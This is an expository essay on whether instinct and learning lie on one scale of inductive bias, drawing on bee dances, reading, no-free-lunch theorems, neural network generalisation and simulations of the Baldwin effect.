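# Instinct and learning as two ends of one scale: whether either can exist in pure form in animals or machines

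## The claim and the terms it uses

Instinct is behaviour typical of a species that an individual shows without having learned it. Learning is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour that results from experience. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long sorted behaviour into these two categories, counting a newly hatched sea turtle's crawl towards the sea as instinct and a dog's sitting on command as learning. In 1996 the computer scientist Peter Turney proposed instead that instinct and learning are opposite ends of one scale, and that nearly everything complex animals and complex learning machines do falls somewhere between. This view is appealing partly because the usual examples, examined closely, fit neither category well.

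The honeybee's waggle dance used to be a standard case of instinct. A forager that has found good food more than about 100 metres away returns to the hive and runs a figure of eight on the comb, waggling along the straight middle part. The angle of that straight run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run lasts longer when the food is farther away. Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, thought a bee's brain "not made for thinking". *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* (Giurfa, 2025) recounts that biologists long took the whole system to be innate. Innate here means only that the bee does not learn it.

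In 2023 Shihao Dong, James Nieh and colleagues tested this by setting up colonies of only young bees of the same age, so that no bee could follow an experienced dancer before its own first dance. (In an ordinary hive, a worker starts following dancers at about 8 days old and first dances at about 12.) The untaught bees still danced, but their dances were disorderly, their angles were less accurate, and they overestimated the distance to the food, according to The Conversation's *Is the honeybees' iconic waggle dance learned or innate*. Twenty days later the angles and the general order had improved. UC San Diego's *Complex Learned Social Behavior Discovered in Bee's 'Waggle Dance'* reports that the bees never corrected the distance code in their lifespan of about 38 days. So a bee can inherit the dance and still depend on older bees to calibrate it.

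Reading looks like the opposite case. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain* that no brain circuit can have evolved for it, because writing is about 5,000 years old and literacy became widespread only in the last few hundred years. Yet the visual word form area, the patch of cortex that responds most strongly to written words, is in roughly the same place in the left hemisphere across readers. To find out why, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, compared resting brain scans of 40 babies less than a week old with scans of 40 adults. They measured how closely activity in one region rises and falls with activity in another. In the babies, the language regions were already more closely linked to the future word area than to the neighbouring areas for faces and scenes.

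The newborn pattern is a rough version of the adult one. Li and colleagues compared the language network's links to the word area and to object areas in babies. They found no difference across the whole network; a difference appeared only in an exploratory analysis of the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's. Ghuman and colleagues suggest that the link to the word area exists because of tasks much older than reading, such as matching lip movements to speech sounds and naming objects. A child still has to learn every letter, but where in the brain this learning takes place seems to depend on wiring present before the first lesson.

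### The older positions

In philosophy, nativists hold that the mind comes with some ideas or principles of its own, while empiricists lean towards a mind that starts blank and gets all its knowledge from perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008) describes the dispute in these terms. The blank slate goes back at least to Aristotle, who compared the mind to a tablet with nothing yet written on it. Its modern form is usually credited to John Locke, whose *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* likened the mind to white paper. Locke rejected inborn ideas and principles but took inborn faculties such as perceiving and comparing for granted. In the early twentieth century the behaviourists, psychologists who explained behaviour by conditioning, took up the empiricist side in the laboratory. John B. Watson allowed for some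 innate behaviour but attributed most human behaviour to learning. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, founders of ethology (the study of how animals behave in natural conditions), then revived the idea of instinct. In their account, a gosling learns what to treat as its mother during a short sensitive period, and one took Lorenz's boots for her, but the following itself is instinctive. Lorenz wanted a sharp line between the instinctive and the acquired. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman replied that internal and external influences interact in too many ways during development for any one pattern to distinguish evolved behaviours from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) sets out his argument.

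Giving up Lorenz's line does not by itself produce a scale. Lehrman did not offer one. Turney did, and took it from machine learning.

### Turney's claim

Most of Turney's *How to Shift Bias* describes a simulation in which evolution sets how much each individual relies on inheritance. The claim about instinct takes up two short paragraphs near the end, where Turney writes that learning and instinct are "opposite poles in a continuum". Turney would rename what people usually call learning "weakly biased learning" and what they usually call instinct "strongly biased learning". The simulation allows pure learning and pure instinct, but Turney thinks neither is likely to occur in vertebrates or in the more complex applications of machine learning.

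Turney's claim is fairly modest, since it is worded as "unlikely" rather than "impossible" and leaves out insects. The untaught bees therefore bear on a stronger claim than Turney's. Turney presents the simulation as an illustration, not a proof, and relies for the facts about human minds on psychologists who had already moved away from the blank slate. If instinct and learning lie on one scale, evolution has an easier way to turn a learned behaviour into an inherited one. If they were different kinds of mechanism, evolution would have to replace a flexible circuit with a hard-wired one. On Turney's view, the same circuit can stay in place while its bias grows stronger over the generations.

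### Bias, strength and direction

A learner, whether an animal or a program, draws conclusions that go beyond its data. Usually many conclusions fit the same data, often infinitely many, so something other than the data, called the learner's bias, has to determine which one it draws. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote Tom Mitchell's early definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. A learner's bias includes the language in which it can state its conclusions, the order in which it searches through them, and the standard by which it decides that one fits the data well enough.

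In an example from Gordon and desJardins, two learners have to work out which blocks will stay put on a table. Both see a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. One attends to size and colour and concludes that small blue blocks are stable. The other attends to shape and concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit everything seen so far, but the learners disagree about a small blue sphere, and that disagreement comes entirely from bias.

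Bias here means neither prejudice nor statistical bias, which is the gap between an estimator's average answer and the truth. Turney shows in an appendix that a learner with the strongest possible bias, in the sense used here, has a statistical bias of zero if that bias favors the right answer.

That proviso is about direction. Paul Utgoff, in a 1986 chapter that Turney draws on, as do Gordon and desJardins, distinguished a bias's strength from its correctness. A bias is stronger the fewer conclusions it leaves open to the learner, and it is correct if it lets the learner reach the true one. Turney's model expresses correctness in terms of direction, which is the conclusion the bias favours, and the bias is correct if that conclusion is true. Direction matters more as strength grows. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney's companion paper on how inherited behaviour can come to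 replace learned behaviour, explains that a strong bias in the right direction speeds learning up, while a learner with a wrong bias is better off if the bias is weak, because fewer data will then correct it.

Rendell (1986), in *A General Framework for Induction and a Study of Selective Induction*, distinguishes biases that rule conclusions out from biases that only rank them. Turney calls these exclusive and preferential bias.

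For the exclusive kind, suppose an animal has to find out which berries are safe, and berries come in eight sizes and eight shades from green to black, making 64 kinds. A rule is any way of splitting the 64 kinds into safe and unsafe, so there are $2^{64}$ possible rules, about 18 billion billion. Now suppose the animal can only form rules that pick out one unbroken range of sizes and one unbroken range of shades. There are 36 possible ranges of each, so $36 \times 36 = 1{,}296$ rules remain. Rendell, who uses the same numbers in an example without berries, measures the strength of a restriction in bits, one for each halving of the possibilities, and puts this one at about 54 bits. Telling the remaining 1,296 rules apart takes only about ten more. But the animal can no longer learn some rules. If the only safe berries are the small green ones and the large black ones, it will never get the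 rule right, however many berries it tries. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, had identified the same problem in programs with a fixed language, which cannot learn any concept that the language cannot describe.

A preferential bias makes a learner favour some rules without ruling out the others. The natural measure of its strength is the amount of evidence needed to overcome it. Suppose the learner with the blocks prefers rules about size and colour but allows rules about shape. It predicts that the small blue sphere will stay on the table, sees it roll off, and turns to rules about shape. One counterexample was enough, so the preference was weak. Now suppose a learner starts out treating one rule as a thousand times likelier than its rival, and each new observation is twice as likely if the rival is true. Ten observations bring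 the odds to about even, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Starting odds of a million to one would take twenty. If the learner gives the rival no chance at all, the bias is exclusive, and no number of observations can overcome it.

In these terms, pure learning is the end of Turney's scale where the strength of the bias is zero and only the data count, and pure instinct is the end where the bias is at its maximum strength and the data have no effect. Learners in between are harder to order than the word "scale" suggests, because the number of conclusions left open and the evidence needed to change the learner's mind are different quantities. The berry-eater has a short list of rules but might switch between them after a single bad berry. Another animal might keep all $2^{64}$ rules open but need a million berries to give up its favourite. It isn't obvious which is closer to instinct.

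### Three claims in one

Turney's two paragraphs conflate three claims that need different evidence: that every learner needs bias, that every instinct depends on experience, and that instinct and learning lie on a single scale.

The claim that no learner can do without bias is closer to logic than to biology. It covers every possible learner, so no experiment on animals or infants could establish it, but a single clear counterexample would refute it. A counterexample would have to be a procedure that reaches conclusions about cases it has not met, using only the data to choose between the conclusions that fit. A machine that learns a great deal with very little built in would not qualify, since its designers still chose its inputs and the form of its answers. Rote memory is an awkward case, because a learner that only stores what it has seen makes no generalisations and so needs no bias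 to choose between them.

Whether any instinct is independent of experience is a question about how animals develop. Evidence against the claim would be a behaviour that appears in its normal form in animals that never had any experience that could have shaped it, including experience in the egg or womb and feedback from their own movements. The untaught bees are partial evidence of this kind, since they danced without having followed a dance, but they had still walked on comb, flown and foraged. Removing an experience can show that it matters to a behaviour, but it can't show that no experience does, because an animal can't be kept alive without other experiences that may have shaped the behaviour. Every animal needs food and warmth to develop, so the claim is trivially true if those count as experience. It is worth testing if "experience" means something that affects the form the behaviour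 takes.

The single scale is the most distinctive part of Turney's proposal, and it could fail even if both ends of the scale turned out to be empty. Every rectangle has some length and some width, and nobody concludes that length and width are two ends of one thing. For the scale to hold, a stronger bias has to go with less influence from the data, and behaviours have to fall into roughly the same order however one measures strength. Behaviours that inheritance constrains tightly and that also depend heavily on experience would count against it, as would an order that changes with the measure. (Critics also dispute whether "innate" names any single property, which would be a problem for the instinct end in particular.)

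The opening examples do not fit the idea easily. In the waggle dance, the basic figure needs no teacher, the angles improve with practice, and the distance code depends on early contact with older dancers, so one number for the whole dance would average over parts that develop quite differently. Turney has a reasonable answer, because the simulation gives each decision its own bias strength. Reading is harder to place on the scale. The newborn's wiring seems to influence where in the cortex reading will settle, but that does not favour one conclusion over another about how to read a written word. If much of what animals inherit is like this, bias strength will not measure a good part of it.

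## Why a learner with no bias cannot generalise

A counting argument comes close to proving that every learner needs bias. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) considered a learner with no bias, which can state every possible rule and drops a rule only when it contradicts something the learner has seen. Suppose this learner must answer yes or no about a case it has not seen. For every surviving rule that gives yes, there is another that gives no for this case and matches the first on all others. That second rule has also survived, because the learner has no data on this case. Half the surviving rules therefore give yes and half give no, so the learner has no basis for an answer. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review of neural networks in astronomy, summarises Mitchell's result as showing that a learning algorithm without bias cannot do better than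 memorising.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose an animal tells berries apart by three yes-or-no features: dark or pale, big or small, shiny or dull. That makes $2^3 = 8$ kinds of berry. A rule calls each kind safe or unsafe, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The animal tastes five kinds. Three are dark (big shiny, big dull and small shiny), and all three are safe. Two are pale (big shiny and small dull), and both make it ill. Each result halves the number of rules that still fit, which leaves eight. They differ only on the three kinds the animal has not tasted:

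| Rule | Dark, small, dull | Pale, big, dull | Pale, small, shiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 3 | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 6 | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 7 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 8 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Every column has four of each answer. Most people would choose rule 4, under which dark berries are safe and pale ones are not, but the five results fit the other seven rules equally well. Tasting more kinds doesn't help predict the untasted ones. A sixth result leaves four rules, which split two and two on each of the remaining kinds, and a seventh leaves two rules, which give opposite answers for the eighth kind.

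If the animal considers only rules that depend on at most one feature, it has eight of the 256 left (everything is safe, nothing is safe, and two for each feature). Only rule 4 fits all five results, so the animal has an answer for every berry. A much weaker bias also works. If the animal keeps all 256 rules but counts those eight rules double, the odds after five berries are 5 to 4 that the small dull dark berry is safe. If the next results agree with rule 4, the odds that it is right about a new kind rise to 3 to 2 after six berries and 2 to 1 after seven, whereas without bias they would stay even.

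Memorising does not need this kind of bias, and pure learning succeeds in Turney's simulation only because the training data include all 32 cases the learner will face. But even memorising involves an assumption. An animal that tastes one big, dark, shiny berry and then eats another like it has assumed that whatever it doesn't register, such as which bush the berry grew on, makes no difference.

A learner that starts with no bias cannot acquire one from experience. An animal that has found colour to matter in berries might look at colour first in mushrooms, but only if it already expects the two to be alike. If the same three features describe mushrooms, there are also 256 possible mushroom rules, and $256 \times 256 = 65{,}536$ ways to combine a berry rule with a mushroom rule. Complete knowledge of berries cuts these to 256, one for each possible mushroom rule, so without that expectation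 the animal has learned nothing about mushrooms. Turney notes that programs which adjust their own bias have done well under a wider range of real conditions than programs with a fixed bias, but that the theorems still apply to them.

### No free lunch

Real learners choose between rules even where Mitchell's learner has no grounds to. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer developed in the 1990s, concern how well learners do on average. Whatever the animal guesses about its three untasted kinds, one of the eight surviving rules makes all three guesses right, three rules make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The average over the eight rules is one and a half right out of three, the same as tossing a coin. An animal that guesses by rule 4 gets this average, and so does one that always guesses the opposite of rule 4.

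*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) states that good performance in some situations has to be offset by equally bad performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) applies this to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. Cross-validation holds back part of the data, tests each method on that part and keeps the method with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most. On unseen cases, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation for as many possible targets (true rules) as it does worse.

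The exact tie depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Wolpert found that with other scores, such as squared error, some methods do better on average than others. One reason is that a learner can reduce its error by hedging, without learning anything. If the true answer is 0 or 1, always answering one half gives a squared error of one quarter, while guessing 0 or 1 gives an average of one half.

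This averaging treats every target as equally likely. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that this way of adding up performance matters only in "a uniformly random universe". If a separate coin toss had decided whether each kind of berry was poisonous, knowing about seven kinds would not help a learner predict the eighth. But real berries that look alike often grow on the same species of plant, and similar plants often make similar poisons.

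Wolpert answered that anyone who rejects equal weighting has to justify some other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, think this misplaces the burden of proof, because equal weighting is also an assumption and Wolpert never justified it. The assumption is also extreme, and they quote the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people who make it strongly biased because they are "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

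I think Schurz's point is a problem for the zero end of Turney's scale.

A learner that treats all 256 rules alike expects the same of a new kind, no matter how many others it has tasted. This is also true of a learner at the other end of the scale, which has nothing but bias.

A weaker theorem holds without the equal weighting, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard it as the valid lesson. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the berry example, one surviving rule contradicts all three of the animal's guesses. If that rule is true, the animal is wrong all three times, while an animal born with the rule would get everything right. This is close to part of David Hume's argument about induction, that we can suppose without contradiction that past patterns will not continue. Some biases may still suit the actual world much better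 than others, even though no bias suits every possible world.

### Simplicity as a general bias

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is an obvious candidate for a learner's bias. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, a short discussion of Schaffer's result, points out that the razor can be valuable only on some subset of all possible tasks, and that real-world tasks might be such a subset. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence that they are in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

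Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least twenty bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to find. Real data usually have patterns. When the researchers used trained networks to compress the correct answers in collections of tables and images, the result for most collections, including the network itself, was much smaller than a plain list of the answers.

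They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. Some of this preference exists before training. Untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, with random weights, still produced repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones, though training strengthened the tendency. In another test, they turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, even though the position of a pixel meant nothing.

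However, simplicity depends on the terms of description. Suppose the animal senses whether a berry is shiny and whether it is "matched", meaning either dark and shiny or pale and dull, but does not sense colour directly. It can still tell the same kinds of berry apart, but "dark berries are safe" now takes two features to state, while "matched berries are safe" takes one. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of terms matters little for long strings of data, but it could determine what an animal concludes from only five berries. A general preference for simplicity therefore still relies on senses that pick out useful features.

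### Bias and variance

Bias also protects a learner from accidents in its data. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, explain this with bias in the statistician's sense. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a fresh data set $D$ of the same size. Let $f(x;D)$ be its answer for case $x$ and $g(x)$ the best possible answer. The average squared error then has two parts:

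$$E_D\big[(f(x;D)-g(x))^2\big] = \big(E_D[f(x;D)]-g(x)\big)^2 + E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]$$

The first part is the square of the statistical bias. The second is the variance, or how much the answer changes from one data set to another.

In nearest-neighbour learning, reducing variance can increase statistical bias. To predict a new case, the learner averages the answers for the $k$ most similar cases it has stored. With $k = 1$ it copies a single neighbour's answer, including any error, so variance is high. Averaging 25 neighbours cuts the variance due to independent errors to a twenty-fifth, but some of those neighbours may be too different to be relevant, which adds bias. If $k$ covers all the stored cases, the learner gives every new case the same answer. Geman and colleagues also consider a learner that ignores its data and always gives a fixed answer, which in Turney's terms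 is pure instinct. Its variance is zero, and its error depends entirely on how good the fixed answer happens to be.

Geman and colleagues argued that a learner with few built-in assumptions could in theory learn almost anything, but would need too many examples to solve hard problems such as recognising objects in real scenes. They concluded that important properties would have to be "hard-wired". In their experiment with handwritten digits, a nearest-neighbour program that compared images pixel by pixel did about as well as a neural network. It did significantly better once they gave it a measure of similarity that ignored shifts in position and tolerated small distortions. This shows that a well-chosen bias reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but not that learning without that bias is impossible. Whether a learner needs too many examples also depends on how many are available.

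### Do very large networks escape?

Turney, citing Geman and colleagues, wrote that a neural network's bias generally falls as its number of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rises. By that reasoning, the largest networks should have almost no bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a 2016 experiment in which image-recognition networks were flexible enough to fit randomly assigned labels. The same kind of network generalises well when trained on correct labels. Its success on new images therefore can't come from an inability to fit random patterns.

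Wilson's explanation is soft inductive bias, a preference among solutions that excludes none of them. Rendell called this preferential bias. Wilson illustrates it by fitting a curve $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ that may use high powers of $x$. The fitting procedure minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, with $\gamma > 1$, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty. The curve can still use higher powers if the data wiggle. In Wilson's tests, a penalised curve with powers up to 15 did as well as or better than both a simple curve and an unpenalised flexible one, on both small and large data sets.

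Networks can have such a preference without an explicit penalty. Each rule counted once in the berry example, but in a network many settings of the weights can produce the same rule, so some rules in effect count many more times than others. Wilson argues that, among settings that fit the data, those that generalise well vastly outnumber those that don't. In one experiment supporting this, researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way, so the preference could not have come from the training procedure.

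Adding weights often strengthens this preference. As a network grows, its error on new cases may fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Wilson argues that the error rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit every training example, then falls because further growth makes simple solutions easier to find. The pattern is not unique to neural networks, since Wilson reproduces it in a linear model. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks favour simplicity more strongly. Wilson also calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, since a flexible model with a suitable preference can keep both bias and variance low. Geman and colleagues' equation still holds, but more flexibility need not mean more variance.

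Large networks therefore need bias to generalise, as any learner does, and *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* makes the same point. They also make the strength of a bias harder to define. A larger network allows more conclusions, so its bias is weaker on one measure, but it may prefer simple conclusions more strongly, which would make its bias stronger on the other.

### How much bias a learner needs

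Mitchell's argument requires a learner to favour some rules over others, but it sets no minimum strength for this bias and doesn't require it to be part of the learning procedure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take in a model along with the data. A Bayesian method, for instance, needs starting probabilities, which the user can choose for each problem. Bias can also come from earlier learning. Wilson notes that a language model trained only to continue text can forecast series of measurements about as well as some purpose-built programs. But a learner's first generalisation cannot rest on a bias acquired by generalising, so something must be innate in an animal. Locke could have accepted this, since he took inborn faculties for granted.

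Whether the innate part has to be specialised is a matter of how many examples the learner gets. A theorem that Wilson uses makes this more precise. Let $P(h)$ be the weight that a learner gives rule $h$ before seeing any data, with all the weights adding up to one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error rate on new cases, $R(h)$, exceeds its error rate on $n$ training examples, $\hat R(h)$, by no more than the last term here:

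$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Suppose a rule fits all the examples, and the learner wants 99% confidence that it will be wrong on at most a tenth of new cases. If the starting weight was $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, roughly 920 examples are enough. If it was $2^{-2000}$, the guarantee takes about 70,000. With equal weights on every possible rule, the last term stays above one half until there are more examples than kinds of case, so the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. (The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is itself a bias.)

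A learner can therefore need far fewer examples if it has a specialised bias that gives the true rule a high starting weight, but a learner with a weak, general bias can still learn if it gets enough examples. An animal with only a few dozen chances to tell safe berries from poisonous ones may well need a specialised bias. We would have to study the animal and its berries to establish that, because Mitchell's argument applies equally to a learner with 70,000 examples.

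## A model in which evolution sets the strength of bias

The obvious source of a specialised bias in an animal is natural selection. Turney's simulation is a simple model of how selection might change both the strength of a bias and what it favours over generations. It builds on a nineteenth-century idea about how a behaviour that every animal has to learn can become inherited.

### The Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation

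The psychologist James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Osborn each proposed the idea independently in 1896. For example, woodpecker finches in the Galápagos use twigs or cactus spines to dig grubs out of branches, and they need very little practice to do it. As Papineau points out in *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, this is puzzling because finding a tool, gripping it and probing with it are each useless without the others. If each depends on a different rare gene, hardly any bird will inherit the full set, and mating will soon split it up again.

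Learning offers a way round this. Suppose some finches can learn the whole trick. A bird that inherits a tendency to pick up twigs has less to learn, so it is more likely to eat grubs, and the gene for picking up twigs spreads. A gene for another part of the trick then spreads for the same reason. After many generations of this process, called the Baldwin effect, the birds inherit most of what their ancestors had to learn. Parents pass on the ability to learn, as Turney puts it, but nothing a bird learns alters its genes. The process is therefore Darwinian and does not need Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired.

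Learning also takes time and energy, involves mistakes, and fails if the right experience never comes along. In a stable environment, these drawbacks give an advantage to individuals that need to learn less. Turney complains that computer scientists have mostly studied how learning helps evolution and neglected this other half of the effect, in which learned behavior becomes instinctive.

The philosopher John Watkins objected that the learning stage is unnecessary. He argued that if using tools is advantageous, genes for it will spread whether or not any bird has learned to do it. Papineau replies that the first of these genes is advantageous only because a bird that has it can learn the rest of the behaviour. That reply works for behaviours whose parts are useless separately. If each part helped a little by itself, ordinary selection could assemble the behaviour without any learning.

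In the 1940s and 1950s the biologist C. H. Waddington studied a related process that doesn't require learning. He exposed developing fruit flies to heat, which caused some to grow wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies and eventually produced a strain that lacked cross-veins even without the heat. Waddington used the term genetic assimilation for the process by which a trait that first appears only in response to an environmental trigger comes to develop without it.

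Papineau suggests one possible explanation for why breeding from flies that respond to heat produces flies that don't need it. Suppose heat deforms a certain protein, and a fly loses its cross-veins only if that protein is deformed and the fly also lacks a second protein that repairs the damage. Waddington would then have been selecting flies without the repair protein. Once most flies lacked it, a single gene that deformed the first protein would have been enough to remove the veins at any temperature. The same gene would have made no difference to the original flies. The experiment shows that selection can fix a response to the environment, but Waddington chose the parents himself, and a missing vein is very different from a learned behaviour.

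### Twenty switches

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built the first computer simulation of the Baldwin effect. They chose a problem that evolution could hardly solve alone. In Turney's retelling, each individual has 20 switches and gains nothing unless it closes all of them.

Each switch has its own gene, which comes in three versions. A 1 closes the switch and a 0 leaves it open for life. A ? lets the individual experiment. Each individual gets up to 1,000 tries, and on each try it sets all its ? switches at random. If it closes every switch on try $i$, its fitness is

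$$F = 1 + 19\,\frac{1000 - i}{1000}$$

An individual with twenty 1s needs no tries and has a fitness of 20. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and a single 0 guarantees failure.

Without the ? version, an individual has one chance in $2^{20}$, about a million, of getting the right genes at random. A population of 1,000 produces only 50,000 individuals in 50 generations. If half of all genes instead start as ?, about three of the first 1,000 individuals have no 0s. Any of these with enough 1s has a reasonable chance of finding the remaining settings by luck. An individual with ten 1s and ten ?s, for instance, has 1,000 tries at 1,024 possible settings, so its chance is about 62%.

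Learning therefore makes a partly correct set of genes worth having, according to *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation. *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) gives the expected fitness of an individual with no 0s for each number of ?s. Replacing one of ten ?s with a 1 raises expected fitness from 7.9 to 11.6. Hinton and Nowlan compare this kind of search to looking for a needle in a haystack when somebody tells you that you are getting close.

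The 0s soon disappeared from their population, but the ?s still made up about 45% of the genes after 50 generations and seemed to have stopped declining. Hinton and Nowlan noted that an individual with only a few ?s learns the right settings almost at once, so there is little selection against them. This is consistent with Harvey's figures, in which replacing the last ? raises expected fitness only from 19.96 to 20.

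Harvey repeated the simulation 20 times for 500 generations. The ?s fell further, to between 6% and 20%, but some always remained, even though full instinct would have been fitter. Weak selection was only part of the reason. The first individual to succeed is nearly 20 times as fit as its neighbours, and within about ten generations, half or more of the population's genes typically descend from it, including any ?s it carried. Selection then becomes weak, and chance differences in who reproduces (genetic drift) determine which gene spreads at each position. If the ? replaces every 1 at some position, selection has no 1 left to favour there. This had happened at one or more positions in 19 of the 20 runs.

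### Turney's 32 cases

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a gene either fixes a switch or leaves it completely open. Turney's model also allows intermediate strengths of bias, and it represents the strength of a bias separately from what the bias favours.

Suppose there are 32 kinds of berry, one for each combination of five yes-or-no features, and each kind is either safe or unsafe. For each kind $i$, an individual inherits a direction $d_i$, which is a guess of 0 or 1, and a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1. It then gets one lesson about each kind, and each lesson is wrong with probability $p$, which Turney calls the noise level. For each kind, the individual follows its inherited guess with probability $s_i$ and the lesson otherwise.

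Each individual then takes a test on the same 32 kinds, and the answer key is also wrong about each kind with probability $p$. Any mismatch with the key gives a fitness of zero. A perfect score gives $(1-p)^{-32}$, which Turney chose so that an individual with 32 correct instincts has an average fitness of 1. At 1% noise, such an individual gets a perfect score 72% of the time, while one that relies entirely on its lessons does so 53% of the time. Mistakes in the key hurt both, but mistakes in the lessons hurt only the learner, so the disadvantage of learning here is lower accuracy rather than the time it takes, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

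Turney let a population of 1,000 evolve for 10,000 generations from random genes. If every strength had been 1, the chance of a perfect score would have been one in $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. With random strengths, it was about $(3/4)^{32}$, or one in 10,000, ignoring noise. The first perfect score came in generation 5. Average strength fell while many of the inherited guesses were wrong, then rose as selection corrected them. Over the last 1,000 generations, when almost all the guesses were right, it averaged 0.54 at 0.1% noise, 0.71 at 0.5% and 0.79 at 1%.

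Starting with strong biases made the search much slower but hardly changed the final result. With an average initial strength of 0.86, no individual got a perfect score until generation 559, by which time the average strength had fallen by chance to 0.66. The population then settled at 0.53, 0.71 and 0.81.

Turney also tried setting the strength himself while the directions still evolved. The strength either stayed at one value or rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 5,000 generations and then stayed at 1. The table gives average fitness at the end of these runs, along with calculated values for the two pure strategies.

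| Bias strength | 0.1% noise | 0.5% noise | 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (pure learning) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Always 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Always 1 (pure instinct) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free to evolve | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Raised steadily from 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Pure instinct has the lowest fitness in the table when a population starts with it, but the population with the highest fitness also ended up with pure instinct, after its bias strengthened slowly. A population that starts at strength 1 needs an individual with all 32 guesses correct, and one is very unlikely to appear among ten million. When strength rises slowly, a wrong guess barely reduces fitness at first and reduces it a little more each generation, so selection can remove the wrong guesses gradually. Turney therefore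 advises designers of learning programs to start with a weak bias and strengthen it. The results come from one typical run per setting, though Turney reports that repeated runs behaved in much the same way.

### Why the strengths settled in the middle

The model's equations imply that a middle strength is never best for any single case, even though the settled strengths of 0.54 to 0.79 seem to support Turney's view that behaviour usually lies between the two ends.

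Suppose an inherited guess is right with probability $c$. It matches the answer key if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $c(1-p) + (1-c)p$. A lesson matches the key with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$. An individual with strength $s$ therefore succeeds on this case with probability

$$s\,\big[c(1-p) + (1-c)p\big] + (1-s)\,\big[(1-p)^2 + p^2\big]$$

Plotted against $s$, this is a straight line with slope $(1-2p)\,(c-(1-p))$, so its highest point is at one end unless the slope is zero. As long as lessons are right more often than not, the best strength is 1 if $c$ is greater than $1-p$ and 0 if it is smaller. Since $1-p$ is how often a lesson is right, the individual should rely entirely on whichever source is right more often. At 1% noise, it should always follow an inherited guess that is right 99.5% of the time and always ignore one that is right 98% of the time.

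The middle values come from mutation and drift. The program stores each strength as eight binary digits and flips digits at random, so without selection the average strength would be about one half. Selection pushes it up only weakly. Once a guess is correct, raising its strength from 0 to 1 increases fitness by a proportion of only about $p$, which is 1% at the highest noise level and 0.1% at the lowest, where the average strength stayed close to one half. Turney gives essentially this explanation, and adds that forcing the strength to 1 at the end of the first experiment would have produced the same final fitness as raising it steadily. The figures 0.54, 0.71 and 0.79 therefore depend on the mutation rate and the population size, and are not estimates of a good balance between instinct and learning.

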